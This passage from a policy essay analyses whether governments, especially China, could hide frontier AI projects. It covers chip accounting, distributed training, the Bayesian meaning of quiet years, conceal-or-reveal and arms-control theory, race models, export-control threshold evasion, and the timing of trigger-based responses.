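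The project would also need chips. In 2025, Bloomberg found plans for data centers in Xinjiang with 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Its reporters then spoke with more than a dozen people who had worked on US investigations or knew about them. According to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*, none of those familiar with the investigations had known about the construction or knew of a smuggling network that could bring 100,000 advanced chips to one place.

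That was weak evidence that no such network existed. The Supermicro case was not yet public at the time. It alone allegedly involved about 141,000 H100e, although nobody has shown that those chips ended up at the same site. Even the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is nearly three times what a site with 100,000 H100e would need. China could also use Huawei chips.

### Secret work in a known data center

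Using an existing data center would avoid most of these problems, because the building, the power supply and the chips would already have an innocent explanation. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk argues that a frontier model is in many ways easier to hide than a mine or a factory. Satellite images don't show what a data center is running, so a government could hide a system among commercial ones.

A project of a given size is easier to hide in a larger data center. The chips for V3's final training run would take up about 2.5 percent of Huawei's Horinger site and 0.2 percent of Abilene. A project with 50,000 H100e would need more than 60 percent of Horinger but only 5 percent of Abilene. If a government took over most of a commercial site, the usual customers would have to go elsewhere, and some would probably talk about it.

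Zhang and her colleagues imagined a secret Chinese AI project. In their scenario, Z.ai builds a model as capable as Mythos, and the government keeps the full version for itself while Z.ai releases a weakened version to the public. Officials persuade other Chinese companies to give the project some of their computing capacity. Reuters learns about part of the arrangement, but few people worry because there is no proof that the hidden model is anything special.

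The story is fictional, but the problem it describes for foreign testers is real. They would have a new Chinese model to evaluate, and it would show a plausible capability gap, so they would have no obvious reason to suspect that a stronger version existed. A slowdown at Z.ai's competitors might be a clue, but a chip shortage would cause much the same slowdown.

### Many small sites

Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange their results after every training step. If the chips are far apart, they spend much of their time waiting. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces the waiting by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes.

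*Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes an improved version, Streaming DiLoCo. The sites exchange only part of the model at a time, which lowers peak network demand, and they keep training during the exchange. The company Prime Intellect had already used an open version of the original method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many, so INTELLECT-1 doesn't show that the method would work for a frontier model.

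Memory limits how small the sites can be. Standard training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or roughly 45 terabytes for a model the size of K3. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so each site would need at least 560 H100s to hold its copy. A container with 100 chips would be too small unless the developers split the model between sites, which would make slow connections a problem again.

A hundred sites with 1,000 H100e each could hold a model of that size. Each site would be too small to stand out on satellite images, but it would need staff, deliveries and a network connection. As an illustration, if each site had an independent 1 percent chance of being exposed in a year, the chance that at least one would be exposed that year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Finding one might not reveal the other 99, although they would probably share suppliers and some staff.

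### How many chips could be missing

However the government arranges the project, it can't use more chips than exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use this limit to estimate the largest possible hidden cluster. Of the world's 20.2 million H100e, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace most of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for as the upper limit for a hidden cluster.

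The limit of a million chips depends on a judgment about how many more chips researchers could trace. Without that judgment, it would be 4.5 million. The limit also covers only chips without a known owner. Epoch AI has located less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, so even a well-known owner may have many chips in unknown locations. If that owner cooperates with its government, a covert project could use those chips without their ever being counted as missing.

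The limit also rises as companies make more chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the total stock Koopmanschap and Barten used in their calculation. If the share of missing chips stayed at about 5 percent, roughly two million H100e would be unaccounted for in a stock of 43 million.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, estimates how much computing capacity China could hide if it had agreed not to. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, summarizes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Both governments control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and then move the chips to data centers that the other side can audit.

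A supplement to the scenario estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States enforces the agreement competently, and that China runs the effort well and starts diverting chips a year before the agreement begins.

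The percentages are small, but in the scenario the world has about 200 million H100e by the start of 2029, ten times the total that Koopmanschap and Barten used. The two ends of the interval in this table are those percentages of 200 million H100e.

| Hidden capacity | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Covert project in one branch of the scenario | about 500,000 | 0.25% |
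| Median estimate, before allowing for later detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |

About half of the 200 million H100e go into AI research and development. The covert project of 500,000 H100e therefore has about half a percent as much capacity as open research, and the group expects it to progress very slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten, a project with 1.5 percent of the world's capacity would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That share is slightly above the high end of the interval, so this is close to the worst case the group considers likely.

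The decade also rests on the assumption that nobody finds the project after it has diverted its chips. The group thinks a project of this size would very likely be discovered later, which makes the calculation pessimistic on this point. But the calculation may be too optimistic about algorithms, because a covert project can copy any that become public, and a much more efficient one could make up for its lack of chips. The plan therefore tries to slow research on algorithms while allowing computing capacity to grow. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario points out that if both governments learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run powerful AI without the other knowing.

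No such agreement exists today, so the estimate doesn't show how much China is hiding now. Washington has no right to audit Chinese data centers, and China could keep one secret without violating any treaty. Hiding even the high-end amount, 1.4 percent of the world's AI chips, would be hard for China. It has 6 to 10 percent of the world total, so it would have to hide between a seventh and a quarter of its own chips. The members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain about this part of their work.

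### Small experiments and scarce researchers

A government can hide research more easily than a large training run. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that AI research appears harder to detect than past secret weapons programs. The only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few of them.

Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Researchers developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, the capacity of a single server. About half took fewer than 10^21 calculations in total, which eight H100s can perform in a day and a half at full speed. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small in the world.

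But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers have to test the promising ones with far more chips. A government could hide the early research in almost any office building, but it would still have to hide a large cluster later.

It would also need skilled researchers. Scher puts the number relevant to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. According to Zhang in ChinaTalk, China has few star researchers, and many of them know each other and have worked abroad. She thinks Beijing would be wary of bringing them into secret work but would have little alternative, which is why she imagined the government absorbing part of Z.ai instead of building a secret laboratory from scratch. If several well-known researchers left their companies at once, their colleagues would notice, though foreign governments might not.

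Large AI projects may become easier to hide as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher expects these systems to do much of it within several years, and leading companies already use them for a growing share. A project that relies on AI systems needs fewer people, so fewer people can defect or talk to reporters.

### What two quiet years show

When no evidence of a covert project appears, an observer should become less suspicious, but often only slightly. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent probability that a rival has such a project. If the project exists, there is a chance *d* each year that the analyst's government detects it. After *n* years without detection, the probability that the project exists is

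*P* = 0.2 × (1 − *d*)^*n* / [0.2 × (1 − *d*)^*n* + 0.8]

If the yearly chance of detection is 30 percent, a project has a 49 percent chance of staying hidden for two years. Two years without detection would therefore lower the probability that the project exists from 20 percent to 0.098 / 0.898, or about 11 percent. If the yearly chance of detection is only 10 percent, the probability would still be about 17 percent.

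| Yearly chance of detection | Probability after two quiet years | Probability after five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 13% |
| 30% | 11% | 4% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true chance of detection. The starting probability matters as much as the chance of detection. ChinaTalk's four writers answered a related question about secrecy, and their estimates ranged from 10 to 45 percent. After the same two quiet years, someone who started at 10 percent and assumed good detection would be at 5 percent, while someone who started at 45 percent and assumed poor detection would still be at 40 percent.

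The calculation also assumes that the project either existed from the beginning or will never exist, but the rival could start one at any time. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that it starts one, and a 30 percent chance each year of detecting an existing project, the probability that a project exists after two years without a detection is 17 percent instead of 11. That probability never falls below about 12 percent, no matter how many years pass without a detection.

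Silence is also weaker evidence for the public than for an intelligence agency that no project exists. American officials watched Fordow for several years before they revealed it, so the lack of public news in those years was weak evidence of what they knew.

### Claims about existing secret projects

The Financial Times reported on the construction of a military complex in southwest Beijing, which Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests could conceal a data center. The site covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Heavy security would not attract attention there, and a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat.

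Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council giving his personal opinion, writes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, based on what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. He adds that China would hide evidence of any such program, but that is true of every possible site, so it is no reason to suspect this one.

The size of the complex is weak evidence too. Webster compares it with a Meta campus planned in Louisiana and puts the campus at about 92 acres, which is roughly the floor area Meta announced for the buildings. The land covers 2,250 acres, more than the military complex. A data center with 10,000 H100e fits into half an acre, so it doesn't need a large complex. Foreign intelligence agencies presumably watch a new military headquarters closely, which makes it an odd place to hide an AI project.

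Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a broader claim in May 2025. He said he assumes that China's "best is behind the curtain", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He offered this as something Americans should always assume, not as a finding, and cited DeepSeek's sudden success as an example of why they should not underestimate China. But DeepSeek had not hidden its progress, so its rise is better evidence of inattention than of concealment. Kuiken also supported a large American program, which a hidden Chinese lead would help to justify.

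Some evidence from the Chinese military points the other way. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests to suppliers. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes them as strikingly explicit about sensitive capabilities in areas such as space and hacking, probably because the PLA wants to attract commercial companies. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of these requests from the past three years and finds that the PLA is buying AI models trained on American chips or distilled from American models.

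If the PLA had much better models of its own, it would have less reason to buy these. But a very secret project would not appear in published documents, and most military units would have no access to it. The purchases are therefore good evidence against a hidden lead across the Chinese military, but only weak evidence against a single well-guarded project.

Beijing may not be racing to build the most powerful general AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. If this is right, a secret cluster for a giant language model is less likely. But the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top-priority project in the Communist Party's technology planning. One of its examples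 is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry have backed since 2020.

Both views could be partly right. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* argues that China is pursuing AGI by a broader route, which includes AI that learns by interacting with real or virtual environments through a body. Local governments have supported large, publicly known centers for this work. The institute in Beijing is public too, so these efforts show ambition but not secrecy. They suggest that analysts who watch only for giant training clusters could miss an important advance.

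The PLA discusses AGI in public. In January 2025 its newspaper, PLA Daily, ran a full-page article on how AGI would change warfare. The article shows that officers are thinking about AGI, but not that they have been given the chips to build it. One analysis warns that the United States could escalate needlessly if it overestimates China's ambitions, and could be caught off guard if it underestimates them.

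### What Beijing can rule out about the United States

Chinese analysts face the same questions about classified American work. Lohn (2026) told the US-China commission in April that China could not try Anthropic's Mythos, so it would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. Mythos was not a government secret. A classified model could stay out of reach for longer, and Beijing might not know it existed.

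The United States would probably struggle to hide a large new site. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the company Gladstone AI, argues that a national project would need a new data center with security built in from the start, and that the infrastructure takes years to prepare. China could watch the construction by satellite during those years. Building on a military base might keep some of the paperwork out of public view, but the building would still be visible. The National Security Agency's large data center in Utah was public knowledge well before it opened, although much of what the agency does there is still secret.

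The US government could hide work inside a known data center more easily than the Chinese government could. Two percent of the Abilene data center's capacity is about 20,000 H100 equivalents, ten times what DeepSeek used for V3's final training run, and Chinese analysts have no way to see how Abilene's operators use that share. If an American company secretly gave an intelligence agency one of its internal models, the company's data centers would look the same from outside.

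Beijing may be able to learn about such work through spying. Gladstone AI's researchers interviewed intelligence officers, AI company employees and others, and concluded that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company, according to The Washington Times. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that the researchers think models could likely be stolen or spied on even in the newest data centers, including Stargate. The researchers were arguing for much stronger security, and outsiders can't check most of their interviews.

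If they are right, Beijing is more likely to detect a secret American project than it would be with satellite images alone, at least while the project depends on those companies. Two years without signs of a project would then reassure Chinese analysts more. But those analysts also know that in 2024 the US-China commission publicly urged Congress to start a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb in secret. That gives them reason to be more suspicious from the start than they would be of a country where nobody had proposed such a program.

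## When does a government gain by hiding progress, and when by showing it?

A government that could hide an AI project may still prefer to show it. It gains by hiding progress if rivals would use the knowledge to counter, copy or punish that progress, and by showing it if doing so would make rivals more cautious or attract allies, customers or investors. Most of the theory about this choice comes from research on weapons, and AI doesn't fit all of that theory's assumptions.

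### Capabilities that still work once the rival knows

A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a method for disabling enemy missiles through a software flaw may not, because the enemy can fix the flaw. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) calls advantages like the missile method "clandestine capabilities". A state can save such a capability for a war by keeping it secret, but to deter anyone with it, the state must reveal it and risk losing it. The paper concludes that states are more likely to reveal a clandestine capability when it could be duplicated and when the rival may be unable to counter it.

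*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives two Cold War examples. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to regain part of the ability. In 1983 the Reagan administration revealed intercepted Soviet air defense communications to show that Moscow was lying about a Korean airliner it had shot down. This disclosure was less risky because other methods could collect similar information and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures.

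A state can sometimes show what a capability does and hide how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that stealth was real but fed them false details. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) recommends the same approach and adds that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because nobody has practiced with it.

AI developers already announce results without revealing the methods behind them. For hacking, a government could also show that its model is good at finding security flaws while hiding the particular flaws it has found. A rival can fix a flaw it learns about, but knowing that the model is skilled doesn't tell the rival which flaws to fix.

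The argument is less reliable where the rival's best response is to copy. Even a demonstration without details shows that a capability is possible, which may persuade the rival to invest in it. A government that reveals an AI capability therefore has to consider how soon the rival could build its own, as well as whether the rival could defend against it.

### Deterrence by doubt

A state may also gain by leaving rivals unsure whether it has a weapon. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small country that can fund a weapons program, which may fail, and can refuse inspections. A big country then decides whether to attack. Some of its possible leaders would never attack, some always would, and "opportunists" would attack only if they thought the small country was probably unarmed.

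If inspections reveal everything, an unarmed country is exposed to the opportunists and has a strong reason to arm. If it refuses inspections, doubt protects it, and it has less reason to pay for weapons. Suppose an opportunist gains 2 from an attack but loses 10 if the country turns out to be armed. With a probability *p* that it is armed, the expected gain is 2 − 10*p*, so a suspicion of just over 20 percent is enough to deter the attack. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore the danger of leaving an armed country alone.)

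Doubt about whether the small country is armed can leave both countries better off than inspections would, but only if the weapon's cost is neither very low nor very high. If it is very low, the small country arms anyway. If it is very high, the small country wouldn't arm even under full inspection. Doubt also leads some opportunists to mistakenly attack a country that is armed.

The result also requires armed countries to have a reason to stay silent. In the model, they worry that revealing their weapons would make them look like the reckless kind of state that shares weapons with terrorists. Without that worry, every armed country would reveal its weapons, and refusing inspections would amount to admitting weakness.

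Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. The doubt did not prevent the 2003 invasion.

For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that a state either has the weapon or doesn't. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that real programs have several steps, and that a state that has completed only some of them may be vulnerable to a preemptive attack. An AI program may never have a clear last step, so doubt about its progress could provoke a rival instead of deterring one. The abstract of *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* describes a model in which one adversary would attack a weak country and another would attack a country that is growing strong. In that model, whether ambiguity makes sense depends partly on how hawkish the adversaries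 are and how good their intelligence is.

### Inspections that reveal too much

If two governments agree to limit their weapons, each has to show that it is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring must reveal enough that cheating would probably be detected, but not so much that the other side would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no deal is possible.

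Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not their armies or air forces. Iraq suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam's belief that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. Baliga and Sjöström explain it as an attempt to look armed. He may well have had both reasons, and either would have looked the same to an outside observer.

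Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying. This assumes that sufficiently open monitoring would always catch cheating, which is doubtful for AI research that fits on a single server.

Inspectors could count the chips in a data center or measure its power use without learning much about the models. To check what the chips are computing, they might need access to code, security systems or the model's weights, which a rival would like to steal. Governments would therefore probably accept limits on hardware more readily than limits on research. Coe and Vaynman likewise expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, because warships are large and easy to distinguish from civilian ships.

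They also assume that a state can hide its attempt to arm, but that the other side knows at once if it succeeds. With AI, a state can also hide a finished internal system, so cheating would be more attractive and a deal would require even more openness than in their model.

### Can it be safer not to know?

Knowing how far a rival has come may itself make a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is

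score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins, and it then causes a disaster with probability 1 − safety. A team can raise its score, and so its chance of winning, by taking fewer precautions.

Suppose there are two teams, capabilities range from 0 to 2, and each team considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* then give these risks:

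| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, but a weak team wins only if the other team is weak too. When the teams know both capabilities, the leader cuts precautions whenever the other team is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. The order of the last two rows can reverse if the teams mind each other's success less, particularly when capability matters little compared with taking risks.

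Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If one state's score is higher than the other's by *d*, its chance of winning is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*md*))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of winning is about 52 percent if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6, and 95 percent if *m* is 30. In the main example, public knowledge of both capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6. Below that, luck matters more, so states gain less by cutting precautions. With public knowledge, states whose capabilities are far apart also learn that they have little reason to compete.

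Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical races. South Africa kept its nuclear program secret, and no rival responded by starting one. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States sped up its own satellite program. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence for it.

Another of their examples doesn't fit the model well. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States didn't back down, and had built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. But Khrushchev was exaggerating, and neither race model includes a state that lies about its capability.

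If these models are roughly right, better monitoring of a rival's AI program doesn't always reduce risk. A government that learns its rival is two months behind might shorten its safety tests, while one that learns the gap is a year might feel less pressure to do so. Published estimates of China's lag differ by several months, so the risk could depend on which one officials believe. Nobody has measured how decisive a small lead in AI would be.

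### Who gains from showing AI progress

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to show what their models can do. Brookings explains that Chinese developers give models away to win users, then sell services such as integration and support. The strategy has worked well enough that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads on platforms like Hugging Face. A company that hid its best models would lose some of these users, and investors would have less reason to fund it.

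A government doesn't receive most of these benefits, and it has other worries. If a Chinese company publicizes a success and Washington responds by tightening export controls, the whole Chinese industry suffers. The operators of China's exascale supercomputers probably kept quiet about them for this reason. Governments fear theft, as companies do, but they also fear sabotage of a program that looks too successful.

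A government that fears export controls doesn't always gain from secrecy, though. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to make its own. An official who thinks this way might relax controls if Chinese chips looked good. Beijing could then gain by showing off Huawei's chips while hiding how much Chinese developers still needed Nvidia's.

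Companies and governments also disagree about the chips themselves. Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 to favor its own chipmakers, although Chinese developers presumably wanted the stronger chips. In the United States, Nvidia wanted to sell to China, but the Commerce Department wanted to restrict those sales. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told chip executives in December 2023 that national security mattered more than their short-term revenue (Fortune, 2023).

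People can also gain by exaggerating someone else's progress. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. According to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and one official called the claim a "sales pitch". Both accounts rely on New Yorker reporting.

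Transformer also cites Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, who told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. This doesn't show that the warning won the contract, and Wang may have believed what he said. The Transformer article is itself an argument that the story of a race has been overstated.

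Claims that a rival is weak can also serve a policy. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which later joined the distillation inquiry, told the Commerce Department that Huawei's chips were so poor that Chinese developers had no viable alternative to American ones, a claim that supported its case for limiting American exports. In each of these cases, officials should ask what the speaker wants from them and look for evidence that the speaker doesn't control.

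### Once the rival knows the trigger

A signpost may stop working when the rival learns what threshold will trigger a response. The rival can stay just below the threshold, move the activity to a channel nobody is watching, or falsify the sign. The best-documented example of staying just below a threshold comes from US export controls on AI chips, although the company that adapted was American.

| Date | US rule | Nvidia's chips for China |
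|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | restricts chips that exceed limits on both performance and the speed of links between chips | A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | drops the limit on link speed and adds one on performance density | H20, with much lower performance |
| April 2025 | requires a license for the H20 | sales stop, then Washington agrees in July to let them resume |

Nvidia's A100 exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, the limit in the 2022 US export rule. Within about a month of the rule, Nvidia was selling the A800, which was nearly the same chip but with links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The US government took a year to close this gap in the rule. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the new limit on performance density to cover both the A800 and the H800.

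Performance density is, roughly, a chip's performance divided by its area. According to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*, the limit on performance density was meant to stop buyers from combining more, smaller chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office behind the rule, also began requiring companies to give notice before exporting certain chips just below the performance threshold, which let the government see who was approaching that threshold.

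Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the new line to enable AI in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The license requirement for the H20 came 16 months later. Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* reports that she also wanted a continuous dialogue with industry, because companies had responded to fixed limits by designing chips just below them. In its letter, the select committee also warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" and proposed a threshold that would move over time. If that threshold followed the quality of China's own chips, Beijing would have a reason to make them look better than they were.

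Nvidia's redesigns were legal and public, so they are not examples of concealment, but a rival government that knew about a trigger would have the same incentive to avoid setting it off. If Washington announced that it would act once China had 100,000 H100e at one site, China could build two sites with 60,000 each, or rent chips abroad. If the trigger were a benchmark score, China could keep its best model unreleased.

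Falsifying the sign is harder, but the alleged use of replica servers in the Supermicro case shows that people will try it. A rival may also want to provoke a response. Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal part of a capability to make competitors spend money on defenses against something they don't fully understand. A false sign of a breakthrough could have the same effect, though Khrushchev's boast suggests that this can backfire badly.

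Keeping a trigger secret avoids some of these problems, but then it can't deter anyone. An announced trigger is most useful if the rival has to give up real capability to stay below it. The 2022 limit on link speed evidently didn't reduce capability enough, since DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which complied with it.

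## What happens to a strategy that waits for a late signal?

A trigger can fail even if the rival never tries to avoid it, because the news may arrive too late. A countermeasure has to take effect within a limited period to help, and that period begins when the rival reaches the trigger level, whether or not anyone has noticed.

### The timing condition

Waiting for a trigger works only if

observation lag + time to decide + time to carry out ≤ time left

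The time left runs from the day the rival reaches the trigger level to the last day on which the response would still help.

Suppose the United States leads by eight months today and has chosen eight months as its trigger. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The lead shrinks by half a month each month, and the response must take effect before it reaches two months. The time left is

(8 − 2) ÷ 0.5 = 12 months

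Washington needs five months to recognize that its lead over China has fallen to eight months, three months to decide on a response and nine months to carry it out. The response would be complete after 17 months, five months too late. Because the lead shrinks by half a month each month, China would by then be half a month ahead (8 − 0.5 × 17 = −0.5).

Counting back from the two-month limit gives the trigger that would have worked:

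trigger = 2 + 0.5 × 17 = 10.5 months

In the example, the true lead is now eight months, but Washington's reports are five months old and show a lead of 10.5. If Washington started deciding today, it would have exactly the 12 months it needs. If it waits until its reports show eight months, it will lose five of those months. Officials could easily make this mistake, because the newest estimate looks like a description of the present.

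The right trigger depends heavily on how fast the lead is shrinking.

| Lead lost each month | Time left from a lead of 8 months | Trigger needed for a 17-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 months | 24 months | 6.25 months |
| 0.5 months | 12 months | 10.5 months |
| 1 month | 6 months | 19 months |

In the slowest case, Washington can safely wait. In the fastest case, the follower covers two months of the leader's progress every month, and the trigger would have to be set at a gap of 19 months. Epoch AI has not measured a gap of more than 14 months for Chinese models since 2023, so that trigger would have fired before anyone wrote the plan, and waiting would not be an option.

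Errors in measuring the lead also grow when a planner uses the lead to calculate a deadline. If the lead shrinks by half a month each month, a one-month error in the lead becomes a two-month error in the deadline. Most estimates of China's lag published in 2026 ranged from three to eight months, and that five-month difference moves the deadline by ten months.

The delays are uncertain too. If 17 months is only the average, a trigger at 10.5 months would lead to a late response roughly half the time. If each of the three steps took two months longer than planned, the trigger would need to be set at 13.5 months.

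Under the condition, a response is also either useful or useless, which is too strict for some measures. Export controls that arrive late can still limit how many copies of a model a rival can run. But a plan to stop a rival from finishing a particular model has to take effect before the model is finished.

### Speed against false alarms

Some of the observation lag comes from caution. A single report may be wrong, so officials wait for another one before they act.

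Suppose a government gets one reading a month on whether its rival has reached the trigger. The reading is positive 80 percent of the time if the rival has reached it and 10 percent of the time if it hasn't. A government that acts on the first positive reading will wait 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 months on average after a real change. It will also have a false alarm about every ten months.

It could wait for several positive readings in a row instead. If *p* is the chance that a single reading is positive, the average wait for *n* positives in a row is

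(1 − *p*^*n*) / [*p*^*n* × (1 − *p*)]

For three in a row, this gives an average wait of about 4.8 months after a real change (*p* = 0.8) and 1,110 months, or more than 90 years, between false alarms (*p* = 0.1).

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for factory inspection that doesn't require an unbroken run. The observer keeps a running score, which goes up with evidence of a change and down with evidence against it but never falls below zero. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold. In this example, a positive reading should add about 4 points and a negative one should subtract about 3. These points are proportional to the logarithms of 0.8 ÷ 0.1 and 0.2 ÷ 0.9, where each ratio is the probability of that reading after a change divided by its probability before. With a threshold of 9, three positives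 sound the alarm even if one negative interrupts them.

| Rule for acting | Average delay | Average delay if concealment halves the detection rate to 40% | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive reading | 1.25 months | 2.5 months | 10 months |
| Two in a row | 2.8 months | 8.8 months | about 9 years |
| Running score of 9 | 3.9 months | 13 months | about 35 years |
| Three in a row | 4.8 months | 24 months | more than 90 years |

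The third column shows how much concealment slows a cautious rule. Halving the detection rate only doubles the delay for a government that acts on one reading, but it makes the delay five times as long for one that waits for three in a row. Concealment slows Page's method less because one missed reading doesn't erase the earlier ones.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes how he defined the best possible rule in 1971. An observer first chooses how long, on average, the system should run without a false alarm. Among the rules that meet this requirement, the best has the shortest expected delay in the worst case. Lorden proved that Page's method approaches this ideal as false alarms become rare. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, Page's method is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard, though the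 standard is pessimistic. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes Moshe Pollak's milder standard, which assumes the worst date for the change but not the worst possible run of earlier readings. Under either standard, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

These results depend on assumptions that rarely hold for a foreign AI program. The observer has to know how readings behave before and after a change, and nobody has measured the 80 and 10 percent figures for any real signpost.

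The table also assumes that the readings are independent, so an error in March doesn't make an error in April more likely. Intelligence reports often aren't independent, because several may come from the same source, such as the defector who invented Iraq's mobile weapons laboratories. Suppose that 10 percent of readings are still false positives overall, but each false positive has a 70 percent chance of being followed by another. Requiring three positive readings in a row would then produce a false alarm about every five years instead of every ninety, because a repeated report from the same source is much weaker confirmation than an independent one.

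Watching more signposts causes a similar problem. If a government follows ten independent signposts and acts whenever any one of them is positive, it has a 65 percent chance of at least one false alarm in any given month.

How much caution makes sense depends on the response. A false alarm every ten months is tolerable if the alarm only starts a study or moves a satellite, but would be disastrous if each alarm led to an attack. Caution also adds delay in the lead example. If the five-month lag already included acting on a single reading, waiting for three in a row would add 3.5 months, and the trigger would have to rise from 10.5 to about 12.3 months.

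### Can rivals cooperate when they learn late?

Two governments might also wait for signals as part of a deal in which each holds back as long as the other does, and threatens to race if it catches the other cheating. Economists study such arrangements as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice again and again. Results called folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation, because future punishment outweighs the immediate gain from cheating. Most of these theorems assume that players learn about each other's actions immediately. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, prove that cooperation can survive even when players learn about them after a delay.

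Suppose two governments choose each month whether to hold back or race. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A government that cheats by racing alone therefore gains 2 that month, but it loses 2 in every later month if the other responds by racing forever. Let δ be the value of a payoff next month relative to the same payoff today. If cheating is detected without a lag, cooperation is stable when δ is at least 0.5.

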